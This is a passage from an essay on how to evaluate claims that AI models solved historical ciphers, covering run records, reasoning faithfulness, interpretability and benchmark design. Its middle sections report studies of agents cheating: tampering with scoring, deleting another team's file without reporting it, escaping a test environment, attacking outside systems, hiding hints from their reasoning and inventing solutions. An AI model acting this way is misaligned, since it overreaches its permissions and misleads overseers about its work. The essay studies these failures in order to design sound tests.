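Records also matter because models sometimes take forbidden shortcuts. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models doing ordinary tasks as agents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate, 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

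Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

These rates don't measure the chance that a given cipher solution is fraudulent, because the tasks were different and the models that solved the ciphers were earlier versions. A model also can't copy the answer to a cipher that nobody has ever read. A false check is the likelier danger. A model may supply a script that prints the plaintext and the word "verified", but a script with the plaintext stored in it would look just as convincing. A user can test for this by changing one number in the ciphertext and running the script again. If the rule is letter by letter, like Urquhart's, only one letter of the plaintext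 should change.

Models have gone to great lengths to find answers that already exist. InternetUA reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test that staff had set up wrongly, so it had no honest solution. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. Some unsolved ciphers may have no solution either, and a user who keeps demanding one puts the model in a similar position.

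Every model that the institute tested for cheating attempted it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives rates from 7.8 percent of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview found the attacks on HAWK and AES. Its cheating rate is not evidence that it cheated there, but it is a good reason not to rely on the model's own checks.

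Telling a model not to look up the answer reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions. With the strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. So even when a user says "we told it not to search," a reader still needs to see the list of searches.

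Audits can also miss cheating. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, built a tool to search its old records for cheating. People confirmed each successful case that it counted, but NIST warns that the tool may have overlooked others. One category of cheating is "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information that the testers did not mean it to have and that it would not have in the real situation. By that definition, finding the 1931 article about the Harwich letter is not cheating if the user only wanted to know what the letter said, but it becomes a problem when the user announces that the model broke the cipher.

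Runs with many agents need a record of every agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports experiments with 20,111 agents that shared their work. When the agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's submission. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In a cipher run, one agent might find the key on a web page and pass it on as a promising guess. The record of the agent that finished the work would then show no cheating.

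### Reasoning text, summaries and later accounts

A model can also describe how it worked. Its reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what it writes while it works on the problem. Companies often show users a summary instead of the full text. A later account is the model's reply when someone asks, after the run, how it found the answer. Announcements often quote such descriptions without making clear which kind they are.

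The full reasoning text is the best of these, but outsiders often can't get it. Even AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For the AES attack, Anthropic released the reasoning text from the session in which the main idea appeared. In it the model reviews earlier agents' findings and reads criticisms of their work. It proposes and rejects several ideas, arrives at the right one and tests it with mathematics and programs, whereas a summary might have included only the idea that worked.

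A model's later account of how it solved the puzzle is weaker evidence than the run record. If the log is still in its context, the model can reread it and describe it correctly. In a new session without the log, it can only produce a plausible story. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described the action as allowed.

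Reasoning text can also leave out something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

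Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6 percent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of the helpful ones. A cipher key found on a web page is a helpful hint, the kind the model rarely acknowledged. The result is for one older model, and *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which models trained to reason were much more faithful than others. Still, a reader should not treat a model's failure to mention a source as evidence that it had none.

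A model's explanation can also be wrong when there is nothing to conceal. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

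The school method is correct and gives the same answer, but it isn't what the researchers saw the model do. The model was trained on many of people's explanations of addition and produced one of those. It was also trained on many books about codebreaking, so its account of solving a puzzle may well begin with counting the signs. If it did count them, the record should contain a program that counted them or a table of the results. A reader can check the rest of the account the same way, by looking in the record for each step that should have left a trace.

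### When the model needs the written steps

Reasoning text is more informative when a model can't do the task without it, because the written steps must then contribute to the answer. If the model can find the answer without writing anything, the text may have played no part in finding it.

The shift-cipher experiments by Prabhakar and colleagues show the limits of this idea. Overall, GPT-4 needed to write out steps to do the task, but many of its correct answers followed steps that contained wrong letters.

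Newer models need written steps less often. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) uses two indirect measures of how far people can monitor a model through its reasoning text: how well the model performs without that text, and how well it can control what it writes there. Better basic training and some design changes improved performance without the text, and later stages of training could increase control over it. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

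Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. GPT-6 Astra read the German radio message, the Enigma message MVUEH and the letter to Marmont, so its reasoning text would be a less dependable guide to those solutions than an older model's would have been.

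No model can search 10²³ Enigma keys by writing sentences, so it has to run a program, and a reader can inspect the code and output even if the reasoning text is sparse. A single clever guess leaves much less to inspect. With the Distich, the decisive step was to see that 32 numbers in each line might refer to 32 petitions, and Jaff writes that the model noticed the clue "almost immediately". Even a complete record might show only the sentence where the idea first appears, and a reader could not tell from it whether the idea came from insight or memory. Tests for memorisation are more useful for such a step than any amount of reasoning text.

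### A network with a readable key

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. This is easiest with a small network built for the purpose. *ALICE*, by Shen and Smith, describes a network with 85 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) that only solves simple substitution ciphers. They trained it on English quotations, each enciphered with a scrambled alphabet. Training on about 1,500 different alphabets was enough for it to solve ciphers with alphabets it had never seen. Those 1,500 are a tiny share of the possible alphabets, so the network can't have memorised the alphabets it was tested on.

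An ordinary network may translate the same letter differently in different places. ALICE averages its internal representations of every A in the ciphertext, then every B, and so on, so that each letter always gets the same translation. The basic version can still translate two different letters as the same letter. In one example from Shen and Smith, it turned both C and U into S, and produced EXOUSE for EUROPE and AFOICA for AFRICA.

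A second version makes this impossible. Its last stage produces a square table of scores, with a row for each ciphertext letter and a column for each plaintext letter. During training, the program repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each adds up to about 1. When the network solves a cipher, it picks exactly one entry in every row and column, choosing the set with the highest total score. Those entries are the key, which anyone can read from the table. The constraint makes this version less accurate on ciphers shorter than 128 characters, where it got 2.32 percent of characters wrong, compared with 1.18 percent for the basic version. Both made almost no errors on longer texts.

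The table shows the deciphering rule, which is "mechanism" in the first sense, but not how the network found that rule. For a simple substitution cipher, a reader can recover the key without the table by comparing the ciphertext and plaintext letter by letter. The table's main benefit is that it prevents contradictions in the network's output.

To study "mechanism" in the second sense, Shen and Smith looked at the answers the network would have given if they had stopped it after each layer. The early layers seemed to rely on how often letters occur, the middle ones formed words, and the last ones corrected single letters. People solve newspaper cryptograms in much the same order. This account of the process is coarse but real, and it came from measurements rather than the network's description of itself.

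### How far researchers can explain general models

Models such as Claude and GPT are far larger than ALICE, and nobody designed them so that a key could be read from them. For years Anthropic's interpretability team tried to explain the insides of models completely by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team had moved towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating parts of its internal activity into text was going better. The company already used monitors based on such tools, though they were not reliable enough to be its main line of defence. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes it as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

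Partial tools may still help answer narrow questions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. They found that it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, but asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiments. A developer could use such a tool to check whether the words of the Harwich plaintext were already active inside the model before it tried any key. If they were, the model had probably memorised the letter.

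Some experiments come close to this. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple detectors on models' internal activity to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the detectors predicted this about as well as another language model that read the whole reasoning text. Once the reasoning was complete, the detectors did better than that model. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues use a related method to find where written reasoning differs from the computation behind it.

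These methods need access to a model's internals, which developers have for their own models and anyone has for open-weight models. A reader of an announcement about GPT-6 Astra can't apply them.

### Waiting until the process is understood

Nobody needs to understand how a language model reached an answer to judge whether the answer is correct, though some people would accept no claim about a model's solution without that understanding. A complete map of Astra's internals would have added nothing to Weierud's check of the MVUEH key.

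The attacks by Mythos are a harder test of this reply, because a reader can't check them all by running them. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish. So does a later attack on a weakened version of the cipher LEA, which Anthropic could test by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack recovered it. But the AES attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages enciphered at the attacker's request, so nobody will ever carry it out. The model found it in a week, and two researchers who were not cryptographers spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right. To do that, they had to understand the method of attack as written down in a paper, but not the model.

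The demand to understand the model's internals is more reasonable for the claim that the model found the answer. Even so, most of the evidence a reader needs is in the run record. A reader can see there whether a user's message contained the key, and if a program produced the key from the ciphertext alone, someone else can run it. Understanding the internals would help mainly with steps that don't appear in the record, such as recalling a plaintext from training. Without a record, a careful writer can say that a person using a model produced the solution, but not how much each contributed.

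Understanding how a model works would be most useful for predicting where else it will succeed. Someone who knew how it weighs a familiar name against a damaged sign could predict which letters it would misread. A single solved cipher isn't enough to make such predictions. Repeated tests on new ciphers can help, and they are practical now, while a full explanation of a general model is not. But test results are most reliable for ciphers like the ones tested. A model that reads a hundred French diplomatic letters may still fail on a Scottish book cipher, and without knowing how the model works, nobody can be sure until they try it.

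## From one success to a claim about ability, and how to test it

The invented post about the Harwich letter ended with "AI can now break historical ciphers." To test that claim, a reader needs the model's success rate, the number of ciphers it solved divided by the number it tried. Most announcements give only the number solved, which is usually one.

One success is very weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Suppose somebody picks a single cipher at random and the model solves it. A model that solves only 5 percent of such ciphers would still do this one time in twenty. The usual statistical standard rejects a rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5 percent of the time, so this success rules out rates below 5 percent but no higher ones.

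### Why the solved puzzle is rarely a typical one

In practice, nobody picks the cipher at random. Jaff let Claude Fable 5.1 choose its own target but steered it away from the hardest ones, such as the fourth *Kryptos* passage, which thousands of people or organisations like the CIA had already seriously tried to solve. The model looked at several problems, dropped those where it made no progress, and settled on Urquhart's Distich. Jaff writes that this one "stood out as unusually tractable" and that solving it was the opposite of an extraordinary feat of codebreaking. Jaff doesn't say in the post how many ciphers the model had rejected.

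Jaff's months of failed attempts with other models count against a claim about "AI" in general, but they don't lower Fable's own success rate. Jaff also thinks that other leading models might have solved the Distich, because the clue was so simple. If so, the solution is as much evidence about the puzzle's difficulty as about Fable's ability.

Jaff reported the failures, but most people who get nonsense from a model post nothing. If forty people each give a different cipher to a model that solves 3 percent of them, the chance that at least one person gets a solution is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70 percent. Readers would see that solution without learning about the failed attempts.

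The age of a cipher is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Church told AFP, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that ciphers like the one in the letter to Marmont often "sit unattended" because historians "have more important problems to solve". According to AFP, reading that letter without digital tools could have taken weeks, which is a lot of work but far less than its 217 years unsolved would suggest.

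Two cases from Tomokiyo's blog show that an old cipher can be solved quickly once somebody tries. Perwich's letter of 1670 had gone unread for 355 years, but Matthew Brown solved it less than two months after it became a public challenge, and nine days after Tomokiyo repeated the challenge on Cryptiana. Cryptiana (2026) records that Tomokiyo asked in April 2026 for help with three unsolved ciphers from the correspondence of the sixteenth-century emperor Charles V. The codebreaker George Lasry replied immediately with solutions from his own solving program. Tomokiyo then found that he had posted one of these solutions himself in 2023 and overlooked it. A cipher listed as unsolved may therefore be one that experts have tried and failed to solve, one that nobody has tried, or one whose existing solution has been overlooked.

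### Finding a solvable puzzle is also an ability

Jaff reasonably replies that many old problems stayed open because solving them took someone who cared enough to spend days on obscure material that might lead nowhere, and a model will do that work for anyone who asks. In a comment on Schneier's 9 September post, a reader called Rontea similarly predicted that whole classes of "unsolved" puzzles might be solved quickly once automation pointed people to the right clue.

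If archives hold thousands of unread letters, a tool that picks out the easy ones and reads them is useful even if it never solves a hard one. Choosing a target well is also part of any researcher's skill. So Fable's success supports the claim that the model can search through neglected puzzles and find one it can solve.

That claim is of little use to a historian who has one particular letter to read, because the model can't exchange it for an easier one. The historian needs to know what share of letters the model can read when somebody else chooses them.

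The two abilities need different tests. To test how well a model chooses targets, a tester could give it 100 unread letters and a week, let it choose which to work on, and count the readings that experts confirm. Any person or program could attempt the same letters for comparison. To test how well a model reads a given letter, the tester has to choose the letters in advance and count every failure.

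### Tomokiyo's list of unsolved ciphers

Tomokiyo's list is closer to a fixed list than any single announcement. He compiled it for human codebreakers, so nobody chose the entries to suit a language model. The whole list was public before people used AI to solve most of it between mid-September and mid-October 2026. This is much better evidence of a general ability than the Distich alone, at least for the letters of diplomats, soldiers and rulers that often appear on his blog.

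It still doesn't give a success rate for any one model. AFP doesn't report the length of the list or the number of solutions, and says only that some people used GPT-6 Astra and others used Anthropic's best models. A cipher comes off the list as soon as anybody solves it with any model, no matter how many earlier attempts failed.

Pooling models this way can raise the success rate considerably. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people set each other riddles, ciphers and other problems. Of the 193 puzzles that every model completed without a technical error, the best model solved 76.7 percent, while 91.2 percent were solved by at least one of the nine. Each model had one attempt at each puzzle, whereas the people working through Tomokiyo's list could try as often as they liked.

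The sudden progress might reflect more attention as well as greater ability. News of the first solutions brought newcomers to the list, and some entries, such as the Charles V ciphers, needed only a person with an ordinary solving program. But attention is unlikely to explain most of the solutions, because skilled codebreakers such as Lasry and Brown had been solving ciphers from the list for years, yet most of it was solved within about a month. Running the programs and models of 2025 on the same entries could separate the two explanations.

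Tomokiyo calls the remaining ciphers "tough problems" that could stay unsolved for years because less relevant data is available to help AI with them. The unsolved entries are therefore as informative as the solved ones. A useful account of the list would start from a copy saved before mid-September and give, for each entry, the cipher's type and length, the model that solved it, the number of known attempts, and whether the key came from the ciphertext or from another document.

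### What cipher benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, so it produces a success rate. But the problems may differ from the ones people care about.

*CipherBank*, from April 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. It uses 262 short texts written for the test, such as a sentence giving a man's birthday and passport number, each enciphered in nine ways, for a total of 2,358 problems. For each problem, a model saw three other texts with their enciphered versions and had to work out the rule and decipher a new message, getting every character right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of 18 models, with 45.14 percent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 40.59 percent. On the Vigenère cipher, the best score was o1's 7.25 percent.

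Those scores measured careful copying more than codebreaking. A person who has a plaintext and its Vigenère ciphertext can find the keyword by subtraction and use a short program for the remaining steps. The models of 2026 can write that program, but codebreakers seldom have the plaintext to work from.

Researchers who study historical ciphers had used AI before the solutions of that autumn, though mostly for other tasks. Of the 27 papers in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology*, edited by Desenclos and Pierrot (2026), eleven concern AI, and the editors note that only a few deal with unsolved cryptograms. Much of the AI work is about turning photographs of cipher signs into text. Antal, Pavuk and Zajac (2026) did the work most similar to the later solutions. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 old postcards, most of them in simple substitution ciphers, and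 assessed the models' transcription and decipherment separately. Their abstract says they solved selected typical examples, which shows what the tools could do but not how often they succeeded.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, July 2026) sets a much harder test, with 191 tasks based on modern encryption schemes. The model gets a scheme's source code, which contains the rule, so only the secret values are missing. It has to write a program that attacks the scheme without further help, and the testers run that program against new secrets. In some tasks the program only has to choose between two possibilities, so guessing would be right half the time. For those tasks, the testers run the program 20 times and require at least 17 correct answers, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 tests.

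The five models succeeded in 65 to 86 percent of cases on the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Almost all of the other 142 schemes lacked a published practical attack, so the testers also made three weakened versions of them. Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model, broke 35.7 percent of the easy versions, 23.6 percent of the medium ones, 16.9 percent of the hard ones, and 8.9 percent of the full-strength schemes. Scores at several difficulty levels show where a model's ability starts to decline, which a single score can't show.

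Testers should look at how each success came about. Together, the models broke 14 of those 142 schemes at full strength. Ten had bugs in the supplied code, two had specifications that left out something that mattered for security, and only two had a flaw in the design itself. Fluri and colleagues also counted a task as solved if either of two runs worked. By that count, a model with an independent 50% chance of success on each run would solve about three quarters of the tasks.

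*Puzzling-Bench* includes a few ciphers that people wrote by hand for other people. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 74.8 percent of all 255 puzzles and 10 of the 15 that users had labelled as ciphers. With so few ciphers, its true success rate on such puzzles could be anywhere from about 42 to 85 percent. The models could not use tools, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model would do if it could write and run a solving program.

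*Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) reports the lowest scores. The researchers drew 40 new black-and-white puzzles and gave each model the pictures, a programming tool without internet access, and 60 minutes. The instructions did not say what kind of puzzle it was. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 26.7 percent over three runs, and five of the eight models scored below 1 percent.

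This is the same Astra that read the Enigma message and the letter to Marmont. A further experiment helps explain the difference. On ten of the puzzles, a hint that stated the central rule raised the average score of three models from 12.2 to 51.1 percent. On the puzzles where the solver had to work out an unfamiliar rule from examples, the average rose from 0 to 85.2 percent. A similar hint that only described how to represent the puzzle made little difference. The models could often apply a rule they were given, but they seldom discovered it themselves. Astra began work on the Enigma message with the German machine already identified, and the Marmont letter used a well-known type of cipher.

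The Distich is a partial counterexample, since nobody told Fable the rule. But the Distich, unlike the drawings, had hints in plain English printed next to the numbers. A test of codebreaking should therefore name the type of cipher for some puzzles but not others, and report the two scores separately.

### A test with new puzzles

None of these benchmarks tests quite what the Harwich post claimed. A test of that claim would start with new puzzles. Suppose a group of cipher historians writes 20 letters in the style of the 1780s and enciphers them by methods of the period. The easiest might be a simple substitution cipher 300 characters long. Harder ones would have several signs for each common letter, signs for whole words, and a few clerical mistakes. The text should be new too, although re-enciphering a known letter is a good way to look for memorisation.

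Each message's length has to be well above its unicity distance, and the writers should show that a solver can reach the answer by fair means. For every puzzle, Hong and colleagues wrote a step-by-step solution and a program that reproduced the answer, and two experts checked that the answer was unique.

Some of the plaintexts should contain unexpected words. *GardenBench* (2026), a small test designed for daily use, puts spelling mistakes into the words models must decipher. If the plaintext contains HARBUOR, a model that applies the key will keep the misspelling, while one that guesses from context will write HARBOUR.

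Difficulty is easier to judge if people have tried similar puzzles. The website Cipher Machines and Cryptology publishes results for its standing challenges. 33 participants have finished one of them, deciphering 1,716 messages between them. In a harder one, open since 2022, only one person has solved two of the three parts, and four people have solved one. These counts help rank the challenges by difficulty, but they don't give a human success rate because they don't include how many people tried.

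In February 2026, Tomokiyo set a useful precedent by testing a claim about ability with a single puzzle. He had heard that codebreakers could solve running-key ciphers but was not convinced, so he posted one and asked for 20 consecutive words of the message (Cryptiana, 2026). In this cipher, the key is a passage of ordinary text as long as the message, and each letter of the key sets how far to shift the matching letter of the message. With the key TIDE, the word BOAT becomes VXEY. Matthew Brown recovered the required 20 words within six days. He used a program to look for places where long dictionary words might fit, then extended the fragments by hand.

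The challenge had a new text, a known answer and a pass mark, but one puzzle doesn't give a success rate. The marking rule also needs thought. BOAT encrypted with the key TIDE becomes VXEY, and so does TIDE encrypted with the key BOAT, so the ciphertext doesn't show which text is the message and which is the key. A tester has to decide in advance whether to accept an answer that swaps the two.

### Sealing the answers

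Readers also need to know that nobody changed the answers or the marking rules after seeing the results. The testers can prove this by publishing a hash of both before the test, which does not reveal the answers.

A hash function is a program that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard hash function, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, so even capitalizing one letter produces an unrelated string. A computer can calculate a file's hash quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its SHA-256 hash or to make two different files with the same hash.

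Before the first run, the testers put the plaintexts, keys and marking rules in a file and publish its hash. After the last run, they publish the file. Anyone can then hash the file and compare the result with the published hash. If even one letter had changed, the two hashes would not match.

The file should contain a line of random characters as well as the answer, because somebody could otherwise discover a short answer by hashing every word in a dictionary until one matched. The hash function should also be one that experts trust. All five models in *CryptanalysisBench* managed to attack Khichidi-1, a rejected candidate for a standard hash function, for which an attacker can make two files with the same hash. A dishonest tester could use such a pair to seal two different answers with one hash.

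The hash shows that the answers stayed the same, but someone could still have leaked them to the person running the model. The people who write the puzzles should therefore not run the test.

### Running the model

The testers should name the exact model and use the same prompt and the same limits on time and cost for every puzzle. Any claim that the model can solve such puzzles should state the settings used, because results can depend heavily on them. In *Visual Cipher Bench*, Astra scored 5.0 percent at its lowest level of reasoning effort, a setting for how long a model works before answering, and 26.7 percent at its highest. More effort did not always raise the score, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.7 percent at its second-highest level and 17.5 percent at its highest.

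Testers may encourage the model if the encouragement is in the prompt from the start and is the same for every puzzle. If a person watches the runs and steps in when one goes badly, the test measures the person and the model together. The testers should also decide how to count refusals. Fluri and colleagues, for example, could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because the models' safeguards blocked the work.

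Web access should be off in the main test. A second round with the web on, and every search logged, would show how much web access improves the results. The answers to new puzzles are not online, so the model could find only legitimate help there, such as a dictionary of the period or a description of a cipher.

Each puzzle needs several runs, because one run can mislead in either direction. Sharma and colleagues gave two models the same 215 puzzles twice with identical prompts. The overall scores moved by at most 1.4 percentage points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles went from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. *CryptanalysisBench* reports that Mythos 5 failed to break a scheme called AIMer when it could request unlimited data, yet succeeded in two harder versions that limited it to 150 and 25 requests.

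### Control puzzles

Ten more items in the set should have no solution, to test whether the model claims to have read a message that isn't there. A test with only real ciphers can't fully show this.

Models have made confident claims of this kind. *Rashid* (2026), a study from March, gave a model texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French under a substitution cipher. The model consistently guessed that the language was English. Where the script was not Latin, it said that the cipher replaced English words or letters with foreign ones. Similarly, in some of Hong and colleagues' failed runs, a model that could not find the rule tended to submit a word that fit the puzzle's theme, sometimes while admitting that the solution was incomplete. Stronger models have since read real ciphers in French and German, but that doesn't show how they behave when a cipher has no answer.

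The simplest control is a string of random letters long enough that no key could turn it into English by accident. A random string of 20 letters probably has a readable solution as a simple substitution, so a model that found one would not have made a mistake. At 40 letters, the chance that such a solution exists is negligible.

Random letters are also easy to recognise, because all 26 occur about equally often. Some of the controls should therefore be harder, such as strings of invented words with the letter frequencies of English, enciphered the same way as the real messages. The prompt should say that some items may have no solution, and the model should end each run with either a plaintext and key or the words "no solution found". Otherwise, the test would partly measure whether the model obeys an instruction to produce a solution. The runs should take place on an isolated computer, because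 the AI Security Institute has seen a model attack outside systems when its task had no legitimate solution.

### Marking and publishing the results

The marking rule should not require anyone to judge style or period. For a cipher, a solution could pass if at least 95 percent of its letters match the sealed plaintext and somebody else can use the model's key to produce the text the model gave. This rule would fail a fluent text about the wrong subject and pass a clumsy but accurate one.

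Ciphers are easier to mark than most puzzles because a plaintext is a definite series of letters, which a short program can compare with the original. People can phrase the answer to a riddle in many ways, so in *Puzzling-Bench* an exact comparison accepted only 45 to 60 percent of the answers that finally counted as correct. A second language model had to judge the answers that did not match exactly.

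Finally, the testers should publish every run, including those that ended in an error or ran out of time. Leaving those out makes a model look better, because it tends to run out of time on the puzzles that are hardest for it. When Sharma and colleagues reran 26 puzzles that had failed for Grok 4.7, its score fell from 55.0 to 50.6 percent. The testers should also announce the test before it starts, so that they can't drop a disappointing result unnoticed.

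### What the numbers would mean

Suppose the model solves 14 of the 20 puzzles, or 70 percent. Twenty other puzzles of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different score. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.7, n is the number of puzzles, 20, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval is centered on 0.668 and extends 0.187 in each direction, so it runs from about 48 to 85 percent. The model might read slightly less than half of such letters, or more than four fifths. With 140 solved out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 63 and 76 percent.

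Running the same puzzles again doesn't narrow the interval the way adding new puzzles does. If the model solves the same 14 puzzles in each of five rounds and always fails on the other six, it has succeeded in 70 of 100 runs. Putting 100 into the formula would give 60 to 78 percent, but the test still contains only 20 different puzzles, so the correct interval is still 48 to 85 percent. The extra runs show how reliably the model solves each puzzle.

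Suppose the model makes no false claims on the ten controls. If its true rate of false claims were 26 percent, this would still happen about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is 0.049. So the result rules out only rates above about 26 percent. To rule out rates above 5 percent, the testers would need 59 controls without a false claim.

A rate of 26 percent would be serious. Suppose the model is given 100 undeciphered letters and can solve 30 of them. If it invented solutions for 26 percent of the other 70, it would give 30 right answers and about 18 wrong ones, so more than a third of its answers would be wrong. The rate might be different for real ciphers that the model can't solve, so the testers should also count the wrong plaintexts it gives for the 20 real puzzles.

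Different results would support different claims:

| Puzzles solved | False claims on controls | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 (48–85%) | 0 of 10 (below 26%) | The model can read a good share of such letters, and its claimed solutions are worth checking. |
| 14 of 20 (48–85%) | 4 of 10 (17–69%) | The model has the same skill, but its own claim of success is weak evidence. |
| 3 of 20 (5–36%) | 0 of 10 (below 26%) | The model solves some such letters, and an announced success probably involved an easy one. |
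| 0 of 20 (below 14%) | 0 of 10 (below 26%) | There is no sign of a general ability with these letters. |

Even the last result would not show that the model misread the Harwich letter. The reader would still judge that reading by the key. The best result would apply only to letters like the ones in the test. If the 14 successes were all substitution ciphers and the six failures all book ciphers, the overall rate of 70 percent would describe neither group, so the testers should report results separately for each level of difficulty and each type of cipher.

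### Work in the archives

Typed puzzles leave out much of what codebreakers do with real letters. Codebreakers often begin with a faded page and have to decide which marks are the same sign. Errors at that stage carry over into the decipherment, so transcription is worth testing separately, as Antal and colleagues did with the postcards.

They also look for keys. Ryabov read the French ambassador's paragraph of 1574 with the help of a later letter. A test that supplied only the ciphertext might have marked that paragraph as unsolvable. According to Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026), the ambassador held his post from 1548 to 1589, so such a letter might turn up anywhere in decades of correspondence.

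When Tomokiyo tried to read the Charles V ciphers, he first compared them with 17 keys that the scholar Olga Kolosova had reconstructed from letters of the same years. He looked for a few distinctive signs, such as a 3 with an extra stroke below it, and found no match, though he admitted that his search was not thorough. A model could search more thoroughly by comparing every sign in every key. To test this, someone could give it a thousand scanned letters, with the right key hidden in the margin of one, and see whether it finds the key and recognises what it is for.

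Such a folder would still contain only what someone had already scanned. Much of the evidence about Urquhart's ciphers came from asking libraries about particular copies of his books. After Lasry's program produced its solutions to the Charles V letters, Tomokiyo noted that someone who knew Spanish well still needed to look at them.
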